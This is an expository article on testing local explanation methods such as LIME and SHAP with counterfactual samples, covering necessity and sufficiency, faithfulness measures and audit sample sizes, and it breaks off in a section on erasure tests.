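# Counterfactual samples for testing local explanations and improving LIME-style approximations

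## Local explanations, counterfactual inputs and realistic data

A local post-hoc explainer is a method for explaining a single prediction of an already trained machine-learning model. Suppose a bank uses such a model to screen loan applications, and the model refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. When the applicant asks why, the bank runs an explainer, which estimates how much each input feature (income, credit history, age and so on) contributed to the refusal. The resulting set of scores is called a feature attribution. Income has the largest score, which is plausible, but nobody can confirm it by reading the model, which may consist of millions of numerical weights.

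The bank can query the model again with a higher income, leaving every other entry unchanged, and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. The £30,000 comes from an example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), where the applicant would be approved with an income of £45,000. A counterfactual sample is an altered input that the model assigns to a different class from the original. If the alteration doesn't change the class, the result is only an attempted counterfactual.

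Researchers use counterfactual samples to test explanations and to improve them. If an explanation ranks income as the most important feature, changing income should affect the prediction more than changing a low-scoring feature. This tests necessity, while a test of sufficiency holds income fixed and varies the other features. Some explainers learn from altered inputs, and ordinary sampling may give them too few cases from the far side of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Counterfactual samples can add those cases. Both uses depend heavily on whether the altered inputs resemble the model's training data.

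### How LIME builds an explanation

The best-known explainer of this sort is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They reasoned that even when a model is far too complicated for any simple formula to describe as a whole, a simple formula, called the local surrogate, may imitate it well near one input. LIME needs to query the model many times but doesn't need access to its internals. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still attributes LIME's popularity to this and to its speed.

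LIME first describes the input in terms that a person can understand, as a row of ones, each marking the presence of a component such as a word in a review.

1. Sample: switch a random selection of the ones to zero, turn the new row back into an input that the model accepts, and repeat this some thousands of times.
2. Query: record the model's output for every altered input.
3. Weight: give each altered input a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
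4. Fit: find the linear model, with only a few non-zero coefficients, that best reproduces the recorded outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted samples the most.

The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. The quantity that the fit tries to make small is a weighted squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'\in\mathcal{Z}}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original input, and $f(z)$ is the probability that the model $f$ assigns to the class in question for an altered input $z$. The binary vector $z'$ represents the same altered input, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of samples. The surrogate is $g(z')=w_g\cdot z'$, where $w_g$ holds one coefficient for each component. The weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance (such as cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

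Ribeiro and colleagues add a penalty $\Omega(g)$ to the loss to keep the explanation readable. For linear surrogates, the penalty is infinite when more than $K$ coefficients are nonzero, which limits the explanation to $K$ components. Minimising the sum of loss and penalty exactly is intractable, so LIME chooses $K$ components with the Lasso, a form of regression that forces weak coefficients to zero, and then computes their coefficients by least squares.

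A small loss means that local fidelity is high, so the surrogate's outputs are close to the model's in the region that the samples and their weights define. It does not show that they are close outside that region. The region depends partly on the width $\sigma$, and Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, knew of no principled way to choose $\sigma$.

### What LIME samples: words and table rows

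For text, LIME creates samples by deleting words. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, the default code picks at random how many of the document's distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which ones. It removes every occurrence of each chosen word and makes 5,000 samples by default. Some versions replace words instead of deleting them, as in the analysis of LIME in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which uses a placeholder for unknown words.

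The review "the food was good but the service was not" has seven distinct words, and LIME removes four of them in an average sample. Removing "the", "was", "but" and "service" leaves "food good not". The weight of a sample depends only on the share of distinct words removed. In the default code, where the exponent is $-D^2/2\nu^2$ with a width $\nu$ of 0.25, "food good not" still receives a weight of about 0.39, compared with 0.96 for a version of the review that lacks a single word.

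Tabular data need a different approach because most models cannot handle a row with arbitrary gaps, so LIME replaces values instead of removing them. According to the LIME package's documentation, it draws numerical values from a normal distribution with the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and categorical values from the training distribution. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe an additional step for numerical features in the default code. The code divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, picks a bin with equal probability, and draws a value from a normal distribution truncated at the bin's edges. The surrogate's input for that feature records only whether the new value falls in the same bin as the original, so a coefficient for income describes an income range.

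With four equally likely bins, an average sample shares the applicant's bin on only a quarter of the features. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) therefore describes these samples as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one, and the distance weights have to make the explanation local. The code also draws every feature separately. Gruber points out in *LIME and Sampling* that this discards all correlation between features, although the original idea was to perturb real data and stay close to their distribution.

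### SHAP in outline

The other widely used explainer is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. SHAP takes the features as players and asks how much the expected output changes when one learns the value of a feature, averaged over every order in which one could learn them. Suppose the model uses only income and credit score, and approves half of all applicants on average. Knowing this applicant's income alone lowers the expected chance of approval to 0.3, knowing the credit score alone lowers it to 0.4, and knowing both lowers it to 0.1. Income then contributes −0.2 if it comes first and −0.3 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −0.25. The credit score gets −0.15 by the same reckoning, and the two add up to the full drop of 0.4. In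 general the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a subset without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output given the values of the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Since the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, practical versions work from a sample of them. One of these, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values. To estimate $v(S)$, these versions commonly assume that the features are independent and fill in the unknown ones without regard to the known ones, so SHAP too can query the model on combinations that never occur together.

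### Searching for counterfactual samples

LIME and SHAP alter inputs at random and take whatever predictions come back. A counterfactual generator looks for an alteration that produces a particular prediction. Wachter and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem. With $c$ for the altered input and $y$ for the output one wants, their objective is

$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(c)-y\bigr)^2+d(x,c)$$

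The squared term is the prediction loss, which pulls the model's output towards $y$, and $d(x,c)$ keeps the altered input close to the original. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. In practice, the program solves for $c$, increases $\lambda$, and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. It starts from several random points because the search can get stuck in a poor solution.

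The choice of distance decides which features the search prefers to alter. As a sensible first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,c)=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-c_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, that is, the typical gap between a value of that feature and the feature's median. Dividing by it makes a change of £1,000 cheap if incomes in the data vary by tens of thousands. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to leave most features exactly as they were, and a counterfactual that changes two entries on a form is much easier to read than one that nudges twenty.

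A single counterfactual reveals only some of the features on which a decision depends. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a set of $k$ counterfactuals at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(\mathbf{K})$$

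The first two terms serve the same purpose as in the earlier objective, but are averaged over the set. The third term favours diversity. $\mathbf{K}$ is a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries $1/(1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j))$. Its determinant is zero when two counterfactuals coincide and rises towards one as they all move apart. The user has to choose the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. A large $\lambda_2$ makes the counterfactuals more varied but requires bigger changes to the application.

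DiCE also replaces the squared prediction loss with a hinge loss. A squared loss keeps pushing the output towards exactly 1 even after the model has approved the loan, so it leads to larger changes than the applicant needs. The hinge loss falls to zero once the output passes a fixed threshold on the desired side of 0.5. However, the search stops after at most 5,000 steps, and some members of the set may not have reached the desired class by then. Anyone who uses the set as a test has to separate these failed attempts from the successful counterfactuals.

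### Validity, proximity and realism

A counterfactual is valid if the altered input changes the model's prediction, which can be checked with one query. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original input under a chosen distance measure. These two properties conflict to some extent because a point very near the original tends to get a similar prediction, as noted in *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on an R software package.

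Neither of the two objectives above has a term for realism. Real data gather in one region of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold, and an input outside this region is off-manifold, or out of distribution. Wachter and colleagues, for example, searched for changes to law students' records that would bring a small neural network's prediction of first-year grades to the average. For a student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48, one version of the search proposed an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6. They traced the fault to a distance measure that ignored the different scales of the two features, and a better one kept grades within the normal range. But a row can be unrealistic even when each value in it is ordinary. A generator that sets age and years of employment independently can produce a 20-year-old with thirty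 years in the same job.

The fragment "food good not" is off-manifold in the same sense. A classifier trained on whole reviews will still return a probability for it, but training did not determine what that probability should be. Worse, the fragment puts "not" next to "good", although "not" referred to the service in the full review.

A counterfactual can be close to a real input and still be unrealistic. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a drawing of two routes across a decision boundary. Both end at valid counterfactuals, but the shorter route leaves the data manifold, while the somewhat longer one stays inside it. Image classifiers are the extreme case, because a change too small for a person to notice can switch the predicted class. Wachter and colleagues observe that this adversarial perturbation is essentially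 a counterfactual, and that the altered picture seems to lie just outside the space of real images. They conclude that it matters at least as much for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as from a near one.

Verma and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty to the objective for distance from the training data. There is no settled way to measure that distance. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours in the training set. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark of counterfactual methods, fits a statistical model of the data's density and reports how probable the counterfactual is under it. These measures can give different results. For example, a point beside a small cluster of unusual training cases has near neighbours but may get a low probability. An earlier review,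 *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found no common understanding of what closeness to the data manifold means.

A counterfactual record can be realistic even when the change that produces it is not. Mothilal and colleagues mention a counterfactual in which an applicant obtains a higher degree and becomes younger. The resulting record may describe an ordinary person, so it can serve as a fair query to the model, but it is useless as advice to the applicant.

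### Faithfulness and plausibility

*CEL* and *counterfactuals* both use "plausibility" to mean realism. In the literature on judging explanations, the word has another meaning, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast with faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. For example, "income mattered most" is a highly plausible explanation for a refused loan because a human loan officer would look at income, and it would be just as plausible if the model had relied on the applicant's postcode. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge consults a model that predicts reoffending and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

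Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out testing faithfulness by people's opinions of an explanation. A person who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people work better with explanations than without does not test faithfulness either. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

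Local fidelity avoids this problem because it compares the surrogate with the model and doesn't involve people. It is still a narrower property than faithfulness, since two systems can reach the same outputs by different reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that much of the field assumes, without stating it, that matching outputs imply matching reasoning. They also doubt that faithfulness should be judged as a strict yes or no. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some input, which a determined critic can always find. They would prefer measures of degree, used to identify the models, tasks and parts of the input space for which an explanation is faithful enough to use.

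## What a counterfactual test can show in principle

Necessity and sufficiency are graded measures, the kind Jacovi and Goldberg prefer. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) define both as probabilities. They argue that counterfactual methods measure necessity, while LIME and SHAP measure something closer to sufficiency. If they are right, a feature with a high LIME score can fail a counterfactual test even though LIME has made no mistake.

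### But-for causes and actual causes

The definitions come from the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of a particular event, such as a refused loan. The theory starts from a legal test, summarised in *Mathematical Explanations* (2024), under which A is a but-for cause of B if B would not have occurred without A.

The test fails when an event has a backup cause. In an example from *Causes and Explanations* (2013), two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, so neither is a but-for cause. The paper's theory handles this by allowing a hypothetical change elsewhere. If the second arsonist had stayed at home, the forest would not have burned without the first match, and that is enough to make the first match an actual cause.

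Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues treat feature values as the possible causes and the prediction as the event. Suppose the model predicts class $y^*$ for an input with $x_j=a$ for the feature or group of features in question and $x_{-j}=b$ for the rest. Then $x_j=a$ is an actual cause of $y^*$ if it meets two conditions. First, under some setting of the other features, the model predicts $y^*$ when $x_j=a$ and a different class when $x_j$ has some other value $a'$. Second, no smaller part of $x_j$ meets the first condition. An actual cause is also a but-for cause if the first condition holds with the other features kept at $b$.

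They illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 when $0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.1x_3\ge 0.5$ and 0 otherwise, where each feature is 0 or 1. At the input (1,1,1) the sum is 0.6. Switching off $x_1$ leaves 0.2, so $x_1=1$ is a but-for cause of the output. Switching off $x_2$ leaves 0.5, which is still enough, so $x_2=1$ is not a but-for cause. But it is an actual cause, because once $x_3$ is off, switching off $x_2$ changes the output.

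### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Few features of a real model are necessary or sufficient without exception, so Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues count how often the conditions hold. Over a chosen set of contexts, meaning alternative settings of the features, they define

$$\alpha=\Pr\bigl(x_j=a\text{ is a cause of }y^*\mid x_j=a,\;y=y^*\bigr),\qquad \beta=\Pr\bigl(y=y^*\mid x_j\leftarrow a\bigr)$$

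The arrow means that someone sets the feature to $a$, whatever value it had before. Necessity is $\alpha$ and sufficiency is $\beta$. Counterfactual methods use a narrower version of $\alpha$, which admits only but-for causes and keeps the other features at their actual values:

$$\alpha_{CF}=\Pr\bigl((x_j\leftarrow a'\Rightarrow y\ne y^*)\mid x_j=a,\;x_{-j}=b,\;y=y^*\bigr)$$

In the three-feature example, $\alpha_{CF}$ at (1,1,1) is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the other two features. If all settings of the other features are equally likely, $\beta$ is 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for each of the others. An ideal explanation would have $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, but no single feature achieves that even in this small model.

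To estimate necessity, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues let a counterfactual generator change only $x_j$ and record the share of attempts that succeed. To estimate sufficiency, they freeze $x_j$ and let the generator change everything else. The sufficiency score is the success rate with all features free minus the success rate with $x_j$ frozen, so a feature scores higher if freezing it makes counterfactuals harder to find.

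These success rates differ from $\alpha_{CF}$ and $\beta$, which are shares of contexts, because a generator searches for a context that changes the class and may find a very rare one. If freezing a feature preserves the prediction in 99 contexts out of 100, its $\beta$ is 0.99, but a good generator will find the hundredth context every time, and the measured sufficiency will be zero.

### What LIME and SHAP estimate

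With binary features and a binary output, a regression coefficient estimates the average output when the feature is present minus the average when it is absent. Each average is a probability, so Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues interpret LIME's coefficient as an estimate of $\beta(a)-\beta(a')$ over the samples around the input. They interpret Shapley values similarly, as corresponding to $\beta$ with an extra term for the base value, because Shapley values average a feature's contribution over the possible settings of the other features.

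Calling this "sufficiency" is a slight overstatement, because a difference between two values of $\beta$ is the average effect of switching a feature, so it also measures change. The main difference from $\alpha_{CF}$ is that LIME averages over many settings of the other features, whereas a counterfactual test of one feature leaves the rest of the applicant's file unchanged.

### Two models with the same coefficients

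A model with two binary features shows how much this matters. Let one model output 1 if either feature is 1 (x1 OR x2), and let another output 1 only if both are (x1 AND x2). Both output 1 at the input (1,1). Now fit a linear surrogate to all four possible inputs, with equal weights. Because the four inputs are balanced, the least-squares coefficient of $x_1$ is the mean output where $x_1=1$ minus the mean output where $x_1=0$. That is $1-0.5$ for OR and $0.5-0$ for AND. By symmetry $x_2$ gets the same coefficient, and the surrogates are

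$$g_{\mathrm{OR}}=0.25+0.5x_1+0.5x_2,\qquad g_{\mathrm{AND}}=-0.25+0.5x_1+0.5x_2$$

They differ only in the constant, which a list of feature scores leaves out. Local fidelity doesn't separate them either, because each surrogate misses each of its four target outputs by exactly 0.25. The counterfactual tests, on the other hand, give opposite results:

| At the input (1,1) | x1 OR x2 | x1 AND x2 |
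|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does changing one feature flip the output? | Never ($\alpha_{CF}=0$) | Always ($\alpha_{CF}=1$) |
| Does keeping one feature preserve the output? | Always ($\beta=1$) | Half the time ($\beta=0.5$) |
| Does changing both features flip the output? | Yes | Yes |

In lending terms, the OR model is a bank that refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default, so an applicant with both problems is still refused after fixing only one. Under the AND model, the bank refuses only people with both problems, so fixing either one is enough to get approved.

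SHAP can do a little better, depending on how it fills in unknown features. If it fills them in with zeros, each feature scores 0.5 under both models. If it averages over the four inputs, each feature scores 0.125 under OR and 0.375 under AND. The two features tie in every case, so ranking them would still not distinguish OR from AND.

Definitions of actual causation differ on OR. Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, which Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues use, each feature is an actual cause at (1,1), so $\alpha$ is 1 although $\alpha_{CF}$ is 0. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) no longer allows the other variables to take values they did not actually have. When lightning and a match could each have started the fire, the modified definition makes the two together the cause and neither one alone. The second part of *Causes and Explanations*, however,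 accepts either arsonist alone as an explanation of the fire in the OR case and neither alone in the AND case, which matches the $\beta$ row of the table.

### What a failed test proves

Suppose the bank changes only the top-ranked feature and the model still refuses the loan. If the feature has few possible values and the bank has tried them all, it has proved that the feature is not a but-for cause of this refusal. If the feature is continuous, the bank hasn't proved this, because the search may have missed a value that would get the loan approved. Both results are consistent with the model using the feature and with a coefficient of 0.5, as in the OR model.

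A successful test is easier to interpret than a failed one. If a valid counterfactual changes only one feature, that feature's original value was necessary for the prediction in the but-for sense, however low the explanation ranks the feature.

After a failure, the tester therefore has to change features jointly. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) gives an example of a short list of rules whose prediction changes only if feature 3 changes together with feature 1 or feature 2. Changing one feature at a time would never change the prediction, even though feature 3 is sufficient for it, as are features 1 and 2 together.

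One can work out those sufficient sets from the joint changes. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) explains that each minimal set of features that can change the prediction is a minimal hitting set of all the minimal sets that guarantee it, and vice versa. A minimal hitting set shares at least one feature with every set in a collection, and no feature can be removed from it without losing that property. Under OR, the only minimal change is {1,2}, and the minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2}. Under AND, the minimal changes are {1} and {2}, and the only minimal sufficient set is {1,2}.

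By the same rule, if the bank tries every combination of values for the three top-ranked features and the refusal still stands, the remaining features are sufficient for the refusal. This is much stronger evidence against an explanation naming only those three than a single failure would be. But exhaustive testing is rarely possible, since twenty features already have more than a million subsets. A joint change that reverses the refusal also needs a follow-up test, because some of the altered features may have played no part in the reversal.

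### A continuous example

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also give a case in which changing either feature alone can change the prediction. The model outputs 1 when $0.45x_1+0.1x_2\ge0.5$, and both features lie between 0 and 1. At the input (1,1), the sum is 0.55. Lowering $x_1$ to 0.88 or $x_2$ to 0.49, while the other stays at 1, brings the sum below 0.5 and changes the output.

With values spread evenly over the range, $\alpha_{CF}$ is about 0.89 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, while $\beta$ is 0.5 for $x_1$ and about 0.11 for $x_2$. Both measures rank $x_1$ first, but $x_2$ scores much higher on necessity, measured by $\alpha_{CF}$, than on $\beta$. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues compared the scores of several methods, including two counterfactual scores that give the share of generated counterfactuals in which the feature changed.

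| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, unknown features set to the median | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, unknown features drawn from training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Counterfactuals by Wachter and colleagues' method | 1.0 | 0.975 |

The counterfactual scores overstate the evidence that $x_2$ was necessary. If 97.5% of DiCE's counterfactuals changed $x_1$ and 96.7% changed $x_2$, at least 94% changed both, and a counterfactual that changes both doesn't show that $x_2$ had to change. Restricting the generator to changing one feature at a time avoids this problem.

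The SHAP score of zero is also fragile. With $x_1=1$ and $x_2$ at a median of 0.5, the sum is exactly 0.5, so the model outputs 1 and SHAP gives all the credit to $x_1$. If the median were 0.49, the sum would fall just under the threshold, and SHAP would split the credit equally between the two features.

### Is the test fair to the explainer?

A defender of LIME could object that its coefficients describe average effects over nearby inputs, not whether changing a feature will reverse the decision, so a failed counterfactual test doesn't show that a coefficient is wrong. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues partly agree. They find that the top features of LIME and SHAP often fail both tests on ordinary classifiers, but they take this as a reason to use several methods, since "importance" has more than one meaning.

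People who receive an explanation tend to take "important" to mean that changing the feature would change the outcome. An applicant who learns that income mattered most will naturally suppose that a higher income would help. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that even data scientists lack a clear mental model of what a Shapley analysis tells them. This is stronger evidence that users are confused than that they read "important" in this particular way, but it means that a technical definition in the documentation will not protect them from a wrong inference.

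*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that the inference is unsafe for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if, when features don't interact, each feature's score is the same as if that feature were considered alone. For moderately rich classes of models, and without strong further assumptions, one cannot conclude that using such scores to predict how the model responds to changed inputs works better than random guessing. The result doesn't show that SHAP is uninformative for every model. But it supports both the objection, because these scores were never a reliable guide to change, and the reply, because anyone who wants to use them as a guide has to test them.

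*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a case where how an explanation is read has legal weight. A US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing them by Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 independently. The Shapley rule credits each half of the combination with 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the credit-use figure was an error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

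This is the AND pattern, and it favours testing by change, whereas the OR pattern counts against it. When an applicant has two problems and either one alone brings the same penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a lender that chose its reasons by testing one change at a time would mention neither.

### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to a general ambiguity in lists of important features. Readers can take such a list to mean that the prediction depends on those features, that those features are enough to support it, or that the scores predict how much the output will change. Each reading leads to a different measure of faithfulness.

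Infidelity belongs to the last reading. For an attribution $\phi$ and random perturbations $\delta$ that one subtracts from the input, it is

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}\delta-[f(x)-f(x-\delta)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

that is, the mean squared gap between the predicted and the actual change in output. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after deleting the top features, and a large fall is good. A third measure, also under the name of sufficiency, is the fall after deleting everything except the top features, so a small fall is good.

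Shanklin and colleagues construct one model and one input for which each of the three measures ranks a different attribution first. The model has four binary features and a score of 20 at the input. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the two highest-scoring features of each attribution.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
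|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly matches the effect of removing each feature on its own. However, the third and fourth features compensate for each other's removal, much as in the OR model. Removing only the third lowers the output by 2 and removing only the fourth lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. An evaluator who perturbs one feature at a time will miss this interaction.

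The choice of perturbation has the same effect on the two-feature models. At (1,1), the coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 have an infidelity of 0.25 under both OR and AND if the perturbations remove one feature at a time, and zero if they remove both at once.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common three-part form: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the measures share a standard of accuracy but rest on different interpretations of what the explanation means, so better measurement alone would not make them agree. The finding of a shared standard partly reflects their method, which includes only measures that use the model's outputs and excludes any that inspect its internal computation. Still, anyone who reports a counterfactual test should state which features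 could change, over what range, and whether success meant a new class or only a lower probability.

### When features depend on each other

The definitions of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ assume that one can change any feature without changing the others. This is always true for the model as a mathematical function, because it returns an output for any combination of feature values, however unusual. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not true of applicants, whose income tends to change with their employment, and leave such dependencies to later work.

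The assumption affects what a test can establish. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in real data, so only (0,0) and (1,1) occur. The OR and AND models agree on both inputs, so a test can distinguish the models only by querying (1,0) or (0,1). Researchers dispute whether a model's behaviour on such inputs should count. If we restrict the contexts to realistic inputs, $\beta$ is 1 for both features under both models.

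Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid artificial inputs by defining faithfulness over the cases that arise in practice. Their framework has two measures. Let $f(x)$ now be the predicted class, $e(x)$ the explanation, and $\mu$ the distribution of real cases. Consistency and sufficiency at $x$ are

$$m^{c}(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\bigr)$$

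$$m^{s}(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\bigr)$$

For instance, an image classifier labels a landscape "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency is the share of images with that explanation that get the label "savannah". Sufficiency is the share with that label among all images that contain a zebra, including those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

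This sufficiency differs from $\beta$ because measuring it doesn't involve setting the feature to a value. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always occur together and the model uses only $x_2$, an explanation that names $x_1$ still gets a perfect score. Changing $x_1$ alone would reveal the error, but the resulting input would be unrealistic.

SHAP is perfectly consistent by construction. Its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output. LIME has no such guarantee. The scope of both kinds of explanation is unclear, so Dasgupta and colleagues do not assess either for sufficiency.

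### How many cases an audit needs

An outsider who wants to check consistency needs to see the same explanation at least twice. The estimator of Dasgupta and colleagues takes each case in a sample and computes how many of the other cases with the same explanation got the same prediction, counting zero if there are none. They prove that the mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$ if the sample size is

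$$n\ge |\mathrm{range}(e)|\cdot\frac{12}{\epsilon}\log\frac{3}{\epsilon}$$

where $|\mathrm{range}(e)|$ is the number of different explanations the system can give. For 2,048 explanations and an error of 0.1, the formula asks for about 836,000 cases. It is a guarantee for the worst case, and experiments needed far fewer. When a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as both model and explanation, so that the true score was 1, the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 cases.

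No finite sample is large enough to estimate consistency and sufficiency if explanations never repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that give identical explanations on every finite sample, although one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other of 0.5. In practice, SHAP explanations almost never repeat because their scores are long decimals. On six datasets, SHAP's estimated consistency was between 0 and 0.03, although the true value is 1. Coarse rounding of the scores raised the estimate to 0.95 on census income data but left it at 0 on a chess dataset.

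*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that come with a region around the input and a simple classifier meant to imitate the model there. Gradient-based explanations fit this description, LIME roughly fits it, and SHAP does not. An auditor, such as a group of loan applicants who pool their files, decisions and explanations, wants to know how often the simple classifier disagrees with the model within its region by more than a tolerated amount.

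The number of cases an audit needs is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, where the locality $\lambda$ is the smallest share of real cases that falls inside any of the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's procedure succeeds with enough cases, but any auditor with too few will get the wrong answer at least a third of the time for some model and explainer. Small regions require more cases because if a region contains one applicant in a million, a group of a few thousand will almost never include a second person from it, and the explanation goes unchecked.

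Regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres, where the middle sphere belongs to one class and the other two to the opposite class. If a linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere is applied within a ball around that point, either it is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With twenty dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion. Real data need not look like this, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suspect that explanations of image classifiers are just as local.

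These limits apply to auditors who see only the cases that come up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that a third party with more access to the model might avoid them. A counterfactual test requires some of that access, because the tester has to choose which inputs to submit.

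## Testing explainers on models whose important features are known

A counterfactual test gives an explainer a score, but someone has to check that faithful explanations get the high scores. An ordinary neural network is no help with this, because nobody knows independently which features it used. A logistic regression is transparent enough to supply the answer. It computes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$$

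so each feature adds its own amount to the log-odds, and anyone can read the weights. A researcher can run several explainers on such a model and rank them by how often they find its most influential features. A good test of faithfulness should produce the same ranking without looking at the weights.

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses models whose important features are known to compare a counterfactual test with older tests that delete features.

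### Erasure tests and their ambiguity

Two of the deletion tests are comprehensiveness, which deletes the highlighted features, and sufficiency, which deletes everything else. Shanklin and colleagues found that these tests could rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Ge and colleagues measure how much the predicted class's probability falls and average this over all inputs.

A third measure, the decision-flip ratio, is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes when the tester deletes the highlighted features. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses erasure tests, scoring LIME and Kernel SHAP on language models by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over increasing amounts of deleted text.

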